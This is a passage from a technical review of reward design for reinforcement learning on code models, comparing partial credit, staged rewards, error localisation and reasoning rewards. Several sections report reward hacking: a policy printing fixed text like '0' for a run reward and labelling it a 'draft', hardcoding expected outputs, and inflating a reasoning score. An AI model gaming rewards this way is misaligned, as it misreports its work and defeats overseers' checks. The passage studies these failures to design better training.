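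The two papers therefore disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Both find that rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed, when used alone, is no improvement on the all-or-nothing reward. Li and colleagues gave their models one attempt per problem, a setting in which VeRPO's gain is also small. Li and colleagues' own weighting made hard tests count for more but didn't correct for the number of easy ones. Weighting by difficulty alone beat ordinary GRPO on Codeforces, although the text of *Beyond Binary* says otherwise. It did worse than GRPO on three of the other four benchmarks. Testing VeRPO's weights on the models and problems Li and colleagues used would settle most of the remaining disagreement.

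Some evidence also supports using partial credit temporarily. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model on synthetic tasks that it almost never solved. The model improved faster and more steadily with a hundred steps of credit for individual tests, followed by the all-or-nothing reward, than with the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Li and colleagues tried a similar schedule and it didn't help, perhaps because their policy needed it less. By the end of training with the all-or-nothing reward, their policy could solve 77 per cent of the training problems at least once in a group of attempts.

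### A small reward for running

Rewarding a program merely for running is easier to exploit than rewarding it for passing tests. For *Agnostics*, a method for teaching models less common programming languages, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 0.2 for a Lua program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output, and 1 for a program that passed every test.

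The policy learned to collect the 0.2, sometimes by writing programs that ignored the problem and printed fixed text such as "0". It often described these programs as a "draft". On 105 held-out Codeforces problems, two runs with this reward reached 13.3 and 15.6 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent for the all-or-nothing reward.

A short calculation shows when this exploit pays. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability s and crashes with probability c. Its expected reward is

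s + 0.2 × (1 − s − c),

while a program that prints "0" earns 0.2 for certain. Printing "0" is better whenever s is less than c/4. If 40 per cent of honest attempts crash, an honest attempt has to succeed more than 10 per cent of the time to be worth making. In an unfamiliar language, a small model may be well below that on many problems, which are the ones that partial credit should help with.

The harm from partial credit is harder to establish on a second benchmark. The two runs with partial credit scored 18.6 and 20.2 per cent, and the main run without it scored 23.0. But two more runs without it, with the same group size and sampling temperature, scored 19.9 and 21.6. Differences of two or three points between single runs can evidently be due to chance, which also applies to other results in this area.

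Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the problem statement, and the policy wrote the expected outputs into its programs. The staged reward of Sijwali and Saha gives 0.6 for printing anything, so it should encourage such shortcuts even more. Their trial can't show whether it does, because it used only 20 problems per model and the best model passed at least one test on just one of them.

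### Locating the first error in a run

Partial credit changes how much reward a program gets, but GRPO still spreads the resulting advantage over the whole program. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, try to direct it to the code that caused the failure. Their method needs a correct reference solution for each problem and works as follows:

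1. A second language model reads the reference solution and lists constraints, such as which data structures a program may use. These go into the policy's instructions, so that its programs resemble the reference.
2. The policy writes 16 programs, and the sandbox runs them.
3. If a program doesn't parse or crashes, the error message gives the location. If it breaks the constraints or is built too differently from the reference, its advantage stays spread over all its tokens, as it does for a correct program.
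4. If a program runs but fails a test, the software runs it and the reference on the first failing input and records the values of their variables after each block of code. The second language model matches up the two records and finds the first block after which they differ.
5. The tokens of that block share the program's whole advantage, and every other token gets zero.

One of their examples asks for the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence, the most numbers one can pick from a list, in order, so that each is larger than the one before. For [1, 3, 3, 5] the answer is 3, but a faulty program returns 4 because it contains `>=` where it needs `>`. It agrees with the reference program until they compare the second 3 with the first. The reference then leaves the best length so far at 2, while the faulty program raises it to 3. The code that runs after this is correct but works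 with a wrong number, so there is no reason to discourage it.

If a 100-token program has an advantage of −0.5, spreading the advantage evenly gives each token −0.005. Assigning it all to a faulty block of ten tokens gives each of those tokens −0.05.

Kumar and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model in this way:

| Where the advantage goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 78.6% | 65.4% |
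| All tokens equally (GRPO) | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| A random block that ran | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| The last block where the runs differ | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| The first block where the runs differ | 82.1% | 68.9% |

The rows are in the order one would expect if the location matters, but the differences are small. The gain of 3.1 points over GRPO amounts to about five of HumanEval's 164 problems. Training took 18 per cent longer.

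The second language model has to be fairly good at debugging. With a debugger of 1.5 billion parameters instead of the usual 7 billion, the trained policy scored 78.9 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 78.6 before training and 79.0 with ordinary GRPO, so the small debugger seems to have contributed nothing. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the policy isn't simply absorbing the debugger's knowledge, because it scored 8.2 points higher than the debugger itself, but most of that gap existed before training.

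In theory, the method can also make bugs more likely. Its reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a failing program can score above its group's average and receive a positive advantage. The formula then assigns all of that advantage to the faulty block. An all-or-nothing reward would avoid this because a failing program could never score above the average, but it would bring back groups in which no program earns a reward.

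Relying on a reference solution is also a limitation. One advantage of testing is that a program doesn't have to resemble a model solution, but here a correct program that breaks the constraints earns nothing. Competition problems usually come with a solution, but for a new feature in a large piece of software, writing the reference may mean building the feature itself.

### Compiler messages and learned scores

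Compilers and interpreters report the line where they found an error, without needing a reference or a second model. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a method tested on web pages written with the React library, turns these reports into penalties on individual lines and spreads each penalty over nearby tokens, with less for those further away. Spreading the penalty makes sense because the reported line is not always the one at fault; a compiler may detect an unclosed bracket only many lines later. The method also uses a style checker and a judging model.

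A compiler can also supply a simple staged reward. One version gives +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for a program that doesn't compile. Among the eight programs for the pairs problem, six would receive −0.3 and the same advantage of +0.52. The near miss would then tie with the programs that print 0 instead of ranking below them. Once all of a policy's programs compile and run without crashing, they again receive the same score unless one passes every test.

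Learned step scores are meant to catch wrong steps in programs that compile and run, which compiler messages can't reveal. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes PRL-Coder, a system that gets its training labels by altering individual lines of programs and checking the results with a compiler and tests. Step labels are therefore easier to get for code than for mathematics, where somebody usually has to judge the step. But the labels are only as good as the tests, since many altered programs still pass. The survey recommends keeping test results as the main reward and using learned scores only to supplement them.

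Results from training with learned scores support that advice. Wang and colleagues compared VeRPO with a method that uses a seven-billion-parameter reward model to score each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the reward-model method did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO. With several attempts per problem, its training collapsed after about 190 steps.

### Rewarding the reasoning before a program

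A program's verdict doesn't depend on the chain of thought that precedes it. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, add a reward for that text. They had a language model write reasoning for programming problems and then produce improved and damaged versions, for instance with a false statement or a missing step. A reward model learned to prefer the better version of each pair. During training, its score r, between 0 and 1, counts only if the program passes every test:

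reward = 1 for the right format + 1 for passing every test + r if every test passes.

This helps when every program in a group passes, because the programs still differ in r, but it doesn't help when every program fails.

A seven-billion-parameter model trained with this reward averaged 58.5 per cent over several coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9 for the same training without r and 50.4 before training. When Fan and colleagues added r regardless of the tests, r rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while the programs stopped improving. Multiplying r by the fraction of tests passed was less harmful but worse than the strict condition. Partial credit for the program thus made the reward for reasoning easier to exploit.

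It is less clear that the reasoning became sounder. On 219 human-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, the reward model picked the sound one 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With accuracy this low, it may have rewarded some other feature that correlates with good programs. The trained model also wrote 23.4 per cent fewer tokens on one benchmark than the model trained without r, so it may partly have learned to be brief.

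After a shorter training run, a model trained with both the compiler reward and the reasoning reward scored 27.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 24.1 with the compiler reward alone and 25.3 with the reasoning reward alone. On the hardest problems, it did worse with both rewards than with either one alone.

### When to improve the tests instead

None of these rewards penalizes a wrong program that passes every test. The leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4 would get full marks from the all-or-nothing reward, the fraction passed and the staged reward. Comparing it with a reference wouldn't help, because that comparison starts from a failing test, and a reward for reasoning would add to its score. If a policy already solves a fair share of its training problems and an audit finds wrong programs among the accepted ones, money is better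 spent on tests than on partial credit.

Improving the tests is also the first fix to consider when every program in a group fails for no apparent reason. A test may require a function name that the task never mentions, so the group may contain correct programs. Partial credit would hide this problem, because those programs would receive nine-tenths of the reward and training would appear to work.

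Stronger tests don't guarantee a better model, and in Zhang's experiment they made almost no difference. The errors were concentrated in a minority of tasks, so it makes sense to repair only those. Adding fifty ordinary years to the leap-year tests would barely improve an all-or-nothing reward and would make the fraction of tests passed less informative.

Denser rewards are worth trying when the tests are sound but the policy almost never succeeds. Easier problems, or a short period of partial credit before a return to the all-or-nothing reward, carry less risk than permanent credit for programs that merely run. Reweighting the tests takes little extra time, adding less than 0.02 per cent to VeRPO's training time. Tracing the first error takes more work and suits a later stage, when most programs run but fail because of a single faulty condition or misplaced line.
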